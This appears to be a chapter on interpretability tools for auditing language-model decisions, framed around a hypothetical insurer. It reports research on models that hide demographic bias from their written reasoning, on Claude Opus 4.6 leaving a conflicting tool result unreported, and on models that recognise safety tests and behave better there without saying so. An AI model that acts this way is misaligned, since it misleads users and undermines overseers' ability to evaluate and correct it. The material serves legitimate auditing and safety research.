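If none of 20 copies matches the real model, p is 1/21, or 0.048. Other comparisons, such as randomising one block of layers or shuffling the labels, take less work. For Mr Weiss, the auditor could also use pairs of files that differ in something irrelevant, such as his street name. If head 7 reacts as strongly to those changes as to a change in the diagnosis, it probably doesn't carry the diagnosis specifically.

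Lan and colleagues also ask researchers to state which inputs and behaviour they are explaining, what kinds of explanation they considered, how much error remains and how uncertain the result is. If several explanations fit, researchers should report all of them. Lan and colleagues want shared guidelines and a public platform where people can post failed replications and criticisms. For patching, they suggest using several sets of prompts and reporting how the results vary between them. These are proposals, and Lan and colleagues say that nobody should rely on this kind of auditing system until people have tested it in practice. The suggestion about prompts probably matters most to an insurer's auditor, because a study of hiring decisions shows how much can depend on the prompt.

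### An audit of hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. They used real résumés and changed the names and pronouns to signal the candidate's race (Black or white) and gender (male or female). Each prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and they averaged the results across the four instructions.

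With short, simple prompts, the difference in interview rates between Black and white candidates was below 2 percentage points in all four open models tested. Adding details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, raised the difference for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed differences of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. These differences disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this last test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text had little effect.

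The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signals changed, but its reasoning for those decisions never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the four open models. They found a direction for race and one for gender by comparing average activations on a separate set of synthetic examples. For each direction u, they calculated the midpoint b between the two groups and moved every activation v to it:

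v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

If activations along the race direction average 3.0 for Black candidates and 1.0 for white candidates, the edit sets every activation along that direction to the midpoint, 2.0, whatever its original value. The edit was applied at every token and in every layer. The remaining bias was typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. Setting activations along these directions to zero instead, a harsher ablation, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

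| Model | Change on MMLU, a general knowledge test (points) | Candidates accepted before the edit (realistic prompts) | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't fully explain the change for Gemma-3 12B. The largest average difference they report is 12 points. Raising acceptance of the less favoured half of candidates to close that gap would increase overall acceptance by 6 points, and doing this for both race and gender would increase it by about 12. Acceptance rose by 13.5 points, so although the edit reduced the bias, it must also have changed how the model judged candidates in general.

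Another of their tests is closer to the problem of redacted insurance files. They removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, did better than those from Georgetown and Emory. Changing the college doesn't show that the models reacted to race, because a college also signals prestige and region. But the edit reduced this bias too, even though the race direction it used came from examples that had nothing to do with colleges. This is good evidence that the models inferred race and used it, and an auditor could not have got it from inputs and outputs alone. Repeating the edit with random directions instead would show how much of the reduction comes from disturbing the model.

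Karvonen and Marks also tried to predict which models would become biased. They used gradient estimates to find internal features that affected the decision. Models with more race and gender features among the influential ones seemed to show more bias later, but Karvonen and Marks draw no firm conclusion from this because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis.

### From one pair of files to other claims

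In Mr Weiss's case, swapping the remark moved the gap by 3.0, and patching head 7 restored half of that. If the checks above find nothing suspicious, the auditor can report that the head's output mattered for this pair of files and was enough to change PAY to REVIEW in the counterfactual run.

Head 7 may not play the same role in other claims. The model might use different heads to process a diagnosis that appears on an invoice or in another language. A few sentences about the employer determined whether the hiring models reacted to race, so an insurer could change its model's behaviour by rewriting the instructions. To support a conclusion about the insurer's files in general, the auditor has to repeat the test on many pairs drawn from those files. Even then, the auditor will learn only how often the head matters in files of that kind.

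Patching is even worse at proving non-use. If the auditor patches all 9,216 heads one at a time and the answer never changes, the model may still have used the diagnosis, because the answer may change only when two heads are patched together, or a later layer may compensate for the patch. For a single pair, swapping the remark is the better test, since it changes everything the remark could affect. Patching can also have a large effect when swapping the remark has none. This happens if one head uses the diagnosis to raise the gap by 0.7 and another uses it to lower the gap by 0.7, and the auditor patches either one. If non-use is defined as an unchanged answer, this pair shows no violation, but an insurer should still want to know that its model processes the diagnosis this way.

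Internal interventions are more useful in Ms Brandt's case if the insurer has redacted the remark but left the antidepressant prescription in the file, because deleting the prescription would also remove information about cost. The auditor could instead find a direction for depression using other files, set it to its midpoint while the model processes hers, and see whether the gap falls. The same edit should leave the gap almost unchanged in files without any sign of depression. If it doesn't, the auditor may be measuring general damage of the kind that Gemma-3 12B suffered. If Ms Brandt's gap doesn't change, the model may not have used her depression, or it may represent depression in a way that this direction doesn't capture.

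## Tracing a pathway through the model

Patching head 7 restored half the gap between REVIEW and PAY in Mr Weiss's file, but the patch did not show what information the head had moved or what later layers did with it. To fill in those steps, researchers split activations into parts that people can label, then estimate how strongly each part influences the next. They draw the result as an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the input to one output.

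### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of a model's activations. For an activation a, it calculates a strength f for every feature in its library and rebuilds the activation from the features' directions:

f_i = max(0, e_i · a + c_i)

â = b + Σ_i f_i d_i

Feature i has one direction for detecting it, e_i, and another for writing it back, d_i, while b and c_i are learned constants. In a common version, training minimises

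|a − â|² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises long lists of active features. A larger λ gives shorter lists and worse reconstructions.

Suppose the activation is (2.3, 1.1, 0.8) and two features are active: "mental illness", with direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and strength 2, and "doctor's letter", with direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and strength 1. Multiplied by their strengths, the directions add up to (2.2, 1.2, 0.8), which leaves (0.1, −0.1, 0) of the activation unexplained. The library usually has far more features than the activation has numbers, because the researchers who designed it suspected that models represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which is called superposition.

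Training produces features as numbered directions without names. To label one, a person or a language model looks at the passages where the feature is strongest and at the words it makes more likely in the output.

### Building the graph

A sparse autoencoder describes a single activation, not how the model got from one activation to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a related tool, the transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Each feature in its cross-layer version reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting transcoders for all the MLPs produces a replacement model made of features.

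The replacement is a rough copy. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To leave out easy cases, the researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. A copy that differs from the original this often can't explain a particular decision, so they also built a local version for each prompt. This version adds an error term at each layer and position to restore what the transcoder missed, and it keeps the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original model's run on that prompt.

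The local version gives exactly the original output because the error terms correct every difference, so the match is not evidence that the two models take the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local version to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

With attention and rescaling fixed, one feature's influence on the next is a simple product:

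edge from s to t = a_s · w_s→t

Here a_s is the strength of the earlier feature, and w_s→t is the total weight of every direct route between the two features, through the residual stream or through the information that attention heads move. If a "depression" feature has a strength of 2.0 and a weight of 0.25, its edge is 0.5. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. A feature labelled "documents disagree" might receive 0.9 from a feature on the invoice date, 0.5 from "depression" and 0.6 from an error term, for a total input of 2.0.

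About a hundred features are active at each position, so a 5,000-token claim file would have half a million active features. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. An algorithm then prunes the graph, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, and researchers group similar features by hand into boxes that fit on a page.

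One graph from Ameisen and colleagues shows how the research model finished "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Separate paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the matching initials, and these feed features that promote the whole acronym. "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it affected the output by changing where the attention heads attended, which the graph leaves out.

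### What fixed attention leaves out

This omission could mislead the insurer's auditor. Suppose the diagnosis made a head attend to a small discrepancy between two invoices that it would not otherwise have attended to. The graph would trace REVIEW back to the discrepancy but might not include the diagnosis, so the insurer would seem to have followed its policy.

Kamath and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adding their feature pairs, which explain attention scores, to attribution graphs. A later experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows how such explanations can help. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Harm features active on the text and a refusal feature active at the answering position together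 lowered the attention scores on the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

The experiment is good evidence that the refusal feature caused most of the errors. It is weaker evidence that the feature worked through attention, because a feature in the residual stream can also act through later MLPs. This objection would not apply if the suppression affected only the heads' queries. Anthropic presents these notes as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting.

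### How much of an answer the graphs explain

When Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, they reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what was satisfying, and chose the cases they published from the successes. An auditor can't choose claims by how well their graphs turn out. If insurance files were no harder than those prompts, the auditor should expect to fail on about three complaints in four, and files of several thousand tokens are probably harder.

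Ameisen and colleagues measure a single graph's completeness as the share of influence that comes from features or input tokens rather than error terms, giving more weight to the nodes that matter most to the output. Even when this score is high, many pathways can include error terms. If features and tokens supply 80% of the influence at every step, only about half of a three-step pathway's influence (0.8³, or 51%) can be traced all the way back without reaching an error term. Ameisen and colleagues also define a stricter replacement score, which counts only the paths that avoid error terms from start to finish.

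Other groups can now build these graphs. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list several re-implementations, including a public library, *circuit-tracer*, that first supported two models, with 1 and 2 billion parameters, and later one with 4 billion. The library also lets users set features to chosen values and check whether the output changes as the graph implies. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" showing the steps a model took, which is fair. The software alone does not solve the insurer's problem, because somebody would still have to train transcoders for the model that handled the claim.

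Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tried the method on GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had worked out part of the mechanism. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. The replacement model matched 59% of tokens, similar to Anthropic's result, and the graph correctly concentrated on the last digits of 1711. The individual features were harder to interpret.

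### How a pathway reading goes wrong

The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" was strongest on the later years in lists of dates, including one written in Roman numerals. Anyone labelling it from those passages would call it "greater than". But when Goodfire measured what the feature promoted for about a hundred starting years, it found that the feature favoured large numbers almost regardless of the start. The feature could promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790, so the label did not predict its effect on the answer. Another feature with similar top passages worked only for starting years between 1706 and 1714. Goodfire suggests that the mismatch between passages and effects may arise because its measurement isolates one feature, while the passages show the feature working alongside all the others.

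An insurer's auditor could make the same mistake with a feature labelled "documents disagree". The passages that activate it most strongly might all describe conflicting invoices, while in Mr Weiss's file it responds to the phrase "does not match" in a note about his shoe size. Labels can also hide a second meaning. In a graph of how the research model identified basketball as Michael Jordan's sport, Ameisen and colleagues put a feature in the "Michael Jordan" box that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They disclosed this choice, and it was reasonable for their purpose, but a reader of the finished diagram would see only the box's name.

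A feature may also be missing from the library. Training favours features that often help to rebuild activations, so a rare combination, such as a psychiatric history with a bill from one clinic, may not get its own feature. Its influence then goes into the error terms or is split among broader features such as "medical history". Error terms have no incoming edges in the graph, so a pathway can't be traced back through one to the input. If 30% of the influence on "documents disagree" comes from an error term, the depression could account for all of it or none.

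Selection is harder to notice because every edge in the final diagram may be correct. An auditor who suspects discrimination can choose from tens of thousands of edges to assemble a path from the diagnosis to REVIEW, and the insurer's expert can assemble one from the invoices. Both paths may exist in the model. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically, but no method covered all their cases, so they grouped features according to the claim they wanted to make about the mechanism.

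The researchers tested their diagrams by setting a group of features in the original model to the opposite of its normal value. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's calculation of 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens. This appears to support the diagram, but suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that the same logic predicts, and the researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

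Across the cases, the effects of the interventions generally agreed in direction with the graphs. But the acronym tests used the range of layers that produced the largest effect, and the interventions held attention fixed. The tests are therefore better evidence that a route exists than of how large its effect is, and they can't detect an influence that works by redirecting attention.

### Labels without interventions

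*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on neuron labels and does not build attribution graphs. The study gave the model 54 moral prompts and used the Transluce platform to list the neurons that responded most strongly. Each neuron's label was a description written by a language model from the passages that activate it. Neurons with labels related to ethics made up about 5% of the lists in every group of prompts. The highest-ranked of these neurons was typically third in the 31 versions of the trolley problem, where one person's death would save five, and ninth in the other prompts.

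Dasdan and colleagues separate four things an audit might measure: how common ethics-related neurons are, how high they rank, what the model answers and what causes the answer. They measured the first three and left causes to future experiments, so they do not conclude that ethics drives the model's answers to trolley problems more than its answers to other questions. They argue that a small share of ethics-related neurons does not mean that ethics has little effect, because moral reasoning may be spread across unlabelled neurons, and that a highly ranked neuron may have no effect on the answer. They also did not check whether individual neuron descriptions were accurate for their prompts. Their example is a neuron that responds to both competitive sports and strategic competition, which could be active in a prisoner's dilemma for reasons unrelated to morality.

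They hypothesize that the wording of a prompt determines which group of features leads, but they also name alternative explanations, including simple word overlap. An auditor who found a "depression" neuron near the top of the list for Ms Brandt's file should be equally cautious, because the doctor's letter contains the word "depression".

### Whether to keep taking models apart

Many researchers once hoped to avoid these problems by reverse-engineering a model completely, which would let an auditor look up the pathway for any decision instead of reconstructing it each time. Two leading teams have since moved away from that aim.

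*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's team did so. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and judged progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations from few features. They later concluded that this measure had taught them little, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. Direct tests were more informative. The team had predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Results on removing dangerous knowledge from models were similarly poor.

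Another case persuaded them that simpler tools could be enough. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. Subtracting a direction for this awareness, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this direction.

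The team now starts from a concrete task with a measurable result and tries simple methods first. Nanda and colleagues still recommend sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. They call complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and do not rule out its working with more time. This advice favours a probe or an edited file for Mr Weiss's complaint, because his auditor already knows what to look for. Features are more useful when the insurer has no complaint to investigate and wants to know what else its model reacts to.

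Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes that it used to aim mainly to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a growing number of investigations into unwanted behaviour, which often depend on identifying the contextual factors that drove a model's decision. The auditor has the same question about Ms Brandt's case. The team, which developed attribution graphs, now uses a wider range of tools to answer such questions.

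Researchers are still developing decomposition methods. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a new type of sparse autoencoder. Outside Anthropic, *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) presents one designed specifically for audits. Normally, each new model needs a new library and new labels. Wu and Che train a single library on four reference models and label it once. To audit another model, they fit a table of numbers that translates the library's features into that model's activations. They then train a second, smaller library on whatever the translation misses, where they expect to find anything peculiar to the new model.

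The tests used versions of Mistral and Qwen with planted flaws, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. The second library ranked the planted behaviour first in all six runs, and an intervention reduced the behaviour's rate to zero without affecting matched controls. On Mistral, neither an ordinary sparse autoencoder nor a library shared between two models ranked it first.

The result is encouraging, but the atlas itself left 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations unexplained, and 73% in Qwen's. The second library picks out what the reference models lack, so it would miss a prejudice against psychiatric patients that they all share. The atlas also calculates which features are active from the reference models' activations, so those models would have to process Ms Brandt's file too. An active feature could then reflect how they process her file rather than how the insurer's model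 does. Wu and Che accept such a feature as evidence about the audited model only with further support, such as a response to an intervention.

Some researchers now think that the trained libraries were unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition and that "a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks". He calls this a working hypothesis, and it makes him more optimistic about understanding whole networks. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main function. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a language model could distinguish passages in which a neuron fired from random text with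 95% accuracy.

Random text is an easy comparison, because a description can pass by matching only the topic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used harder comparisons. Single neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with single neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished designs, but expects at least some to transfer.

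Neurons would have an advantage in an audit because they belong to the model that made the decision. The auditor would not have to defend a replacement model or explain error terms, but would still have to find out how attention heads moved information between neurons and which of the many active neurons mattered.

### What a graph adds to the audit file

In Mr Weiss's case, a graph could turn "head 7 matters" into a more specific hypothesis. For example, a depression feature on the doctor's remark might feed, through head 7, a feature for unreliable claimants, which raises the REVIEW score. Swapping the remark or patching the head would not have suggested this pathway. With this hypothesis, the insurer would have something to correct and a reason to check other claims where the same feature is active.

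The auditor then has to test the hypothesis by suppressing the depression feature at that position in the insurer's own model. The model should recompute its attention during the test, because the diagnosis may affect the output by redirecting attention. To limit cherry-picking, the auditor should choose the features, layers and suppression strength beforehand and write down the expected change in the gap. Applying the same suppression to equally strong features from the letter, such as one for the knee injury, would show how much of the effect comes from general disruption.

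Swapping the remark changed Mr Weiss's gap by 3.0. If suppressing the feature lowers the gap from 2.0 to 0.8, the pathway accounts for 1.2 of that 3.0, or 40%. The rest of the effect may have passed through other pathways or unlabelled activations, or later layers may have partly compensated for the suppression. If suppressing the feature hardly changes the gap, the auditor should record the pathway as unconfirmed, even if its labels look sensible.

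The file should also state how much of the influence came from error terms and which other groupings of features the auditor tried. An auditor without permission to read the claim can't receive the whole graph, because its starting nodes are the words of the letter. Even with those words removed, a feature labelled "depression" could still reveal private information from the claim.

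## Translating activations into words

An auditor using an attribution graph has to turn hundreds of labelled features into an account of the decision. An activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations, writes such an account in sentences. Anthropic used verbalizers when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and later models before release. A verbalizer's output is much easier to interpret than a graph, but verbalizers can make things up, as other language models do.

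### Asking questions about an activation

Anthropic published a design called the activation oracle in December 2025. An oracle starts as a copy of the target model, the one whose activations it will interpret. Its prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens, and software adds the target's activations to the oracle's residual stream at those tokens. The oracle learns from three kinds of task with known answers. It answers questions about how the target behaves under instructions that only the target received, such as "talk like a pirate". It answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive. It also predicts the words just before or after the token that the activation came from, a task that needs no labels.

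One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers took activations from the token that opens the model's reply and asked the oracle for the word. They ran four auditing tasks, most of them about secrets of this kind, and oracles were the best method or tied for best on three.

For Ms Brandt's redacted file, the auditor could ask the oracle whether the claimant has a history of depression, without collecting the 2,000 labelled files that a probe needs. But the oracle might work out the answer itself. Anthropic gives the example of a model whose activations encode several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle might draw that conclusion from the clues and report it as the model's own. It could likewise infer depression from an antidepressant prescription when the insurer's model had not.

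Oracles are also often wrong. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), four oracles named the secret word correctly in 17 to 65% of samples. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that some oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On one task about flattery, the printed answers were right half the time, no better than guessing, but the difference between the Yes and No logits had an AUC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues also asked for the secret word ten times and kept only answers that at least eight samples agreed on. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the items. This filter would not help with the Irish user, because an oracle that always draws the same inference gives the same answer ten times.

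### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

An auditor can only ask an oracle about things the auditor has thought of. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, drop the question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs a verbalizer, which turns an activation h into a description z, with a reconstructor R, which tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the two:

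L = average of |h − R(z)|²

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

A reconstructor that always outputs the average would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If outputting the average gives a squared error of 0.8 and the reconstructor reduces it to 0.24, the FVE is 0.7.

Both parts start as copies of the target model, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one being described. An untrained copy produces nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there in order to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the cut,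 and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Every NLA therefore starts out imitating Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about another model's thoughts, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The verbalizer is then trained with reinforcement learning. It generates several descriptions of each activation, and descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions receive higher rewards. Training makes these descriptions more likely, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial state. The reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions at the same time. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

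The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two parts could develop a private code. To test for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation undescribed, and a close decision like Ms Brandt's could depend on that part. Describing every activation also takes a lot of compute, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each one. One layer of a 5,000-token claim file would take 2.5 million tokens. For longer files, the auditor has to choose which positions to describe and may choose the wrong ones.

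### The tool result that Claude did not report

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored what its tools returned. In one case the user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

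The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 while processing the question and later used that answer instead of the tool's. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive anyone.

An attribution graph supported the first part of this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem, before the tool had run. When Claude produced its answer, attention heads drew on both this precomputed result and the tool's, but more strongly on the first. The graph did not settle whether Claude was being deceptive. That interpretation rests on where a few phrases appeared in the descriptions, and an intention to mislead could have been present earlier, in a layer the NLA didn't cover or in variation it didn't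 capture. If Claude were the insurer's model, the auditor could report with some confidence where the number came from, but not why Claude didn't mention the other one.

It is also unclear how much the NLA contributed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for likely explanations. In all ten attempts by each model, the first guess was that Claude had calculated the answer itself and trusted its own result over the tool's. The NLA gave the researchers evidence for that guess from inside the model, but an experienced auditor would probably have thought of it without the NLA.

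### Suspecting a test without writing it down

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, without mentioning its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such cases in Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. For each transcript, they ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from the model's responses, and counted the transcript as test-aware if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions. As a control, they used 50 real coding sessions. The method flagged 2 of them (4%), which they treat as an approximate noise floor.

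The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The model wrote that it suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, in which it has the opportunity to blackmail an engineer.

The noise floor is a rough estimate. With 2 flags in 50 sessions, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 14%, so an evaluation with 8% of transcripts flagged would not clearly be above it. Counting a transcript as flagged if any of its 50 descriptions is flagged also raises the false alarm rate, just as taking the highest score across all positions does for a probe.

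Two further experiments make the finding more convincing. Adding a direction for "being tested" to the model's activations raised the rate on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the rate. This result is partly expected, because the NLA reads the same activations that the researchers altered. The other experiment left the activations alone and made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were within noise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure rises and falls with the model's suspicion, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA showed suspicion in fewer transcripts than the model's own writing did, apparently because the 50 random tokens usually missed the relevant passage. Even descriptions of neighbouring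 tokens did not mention a test.

Nobody can observe a model's suspicion directly to check such results. As a substitute, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to print the sign § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. Activation oracles reached a median AUC of 0.632 across four sets of prompts, and the best linear probe reached 0.661. None of the methods they tested was reliable, but they did not test NLAs. The sign is also an imperfect label, since two of the sets were both tests, yet the model printed it on 99.7% of the exam-style questions in one and only 5% of the harmful requests in the other.

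### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text the target model was processing. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract the checkable claims from descriptions and compare each with the original text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names, quotations or other specifics, and most of the false claims were related to the subject. They also compared descriptions of neighbouring tokens and found that a claim that appeared in several of the last ten descriptions was more likely to be true than one that appeared once.

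If an NLA described Ms Brandt's file as a medical letter about anxiety treatment in Hamburg in 2019, the auditor should trust "medical letter about mental health" more than the city, the year or the diagnosis.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common the problem is in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They also tested whether the descriptions were useful by giving another model only the description and asking it to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates.

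| Model described | Correct continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Share of the description those claims take up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

In one example, the text states that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicates that someone's real name is coming up, but gives it as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell. Such a description is useful for picking a continuation but can't serve as a record of what the text contained. The percentages overstate how many claims are false, because they include claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts.

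More training does not seem to reduce false claims. Anthropic found that their rate stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a false description can still contain enough information to identify the activation, so good reconstruction does not show that the description is true. If the verbalizer always wrote "anxiety" when the activation encoded depression, the reconstructor, which is trained alongside it, would learn to turn "anxiety" back into the activation for depression. The loss would be low even though the description was wrong. Translating the description into French would not expose the error, since the French word for anxiety is just as wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found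 that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

Researchers have tried to reduce unsupported claims through training. Lek and colleagues changed the reward so that it depends on the whole range of activations that fit a description, rather than a single best guess, and this slowed the growth of unsupported claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage in which a language model rewarded claims it could verify against the text and penalised false ones. This improved accuracy substantially, but when they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judging model was instructed to ignore claims about the inner state of the model being described, because it could not check them. This kind of training may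 therefore make an NLA more accurate about a claim file without making it more accurate about how the model reasoned, and an auditor might wrongly take the first improvement as evidence of the second.

All these checks compare the description with the original text, which Ms Brandt's auditor is not allowed to read. The auditor could still count how often a claim recurs across tokens, but would be relying on a tendency that researchers measured on other texts. The descriptions may also disclose parts of her file, in which case the auditor might not be allowed to read them either. Even someone with the file has nothing to check a claim such as "the model finds this claimant unreliable" against.

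Researchers can test claims about a model's reasoning only indirectly, in situations they set up themselves. Bazzani and Mossing gave a small Qwen model clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it made up a result without disclosing this. Some descriptions of the made-up passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", and the method raised false alarms on only about 1% of honest transcripts. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare NLA designs.

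Another kind of tool would give the auditor something to check without the file. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to write passages that produce an activation similar to the one under study. Anyone with access to the target model can run a passage through it and measure the similarity. Using these passages, a judge picked the right concept for 95.8% of 334 known directions, about the same as with NLA descriptions (92.8%). The auditor would still have to decide which aspect of a matching passage the activation reflects.

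### Whose knowledge is in the description?

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether verbalizers reveal anything that an auditor could not get from the input text. They tested two earlier methods on models with 8 billion parameters: LIT, a forerunner of the activation oracle, and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model that has had no special training.

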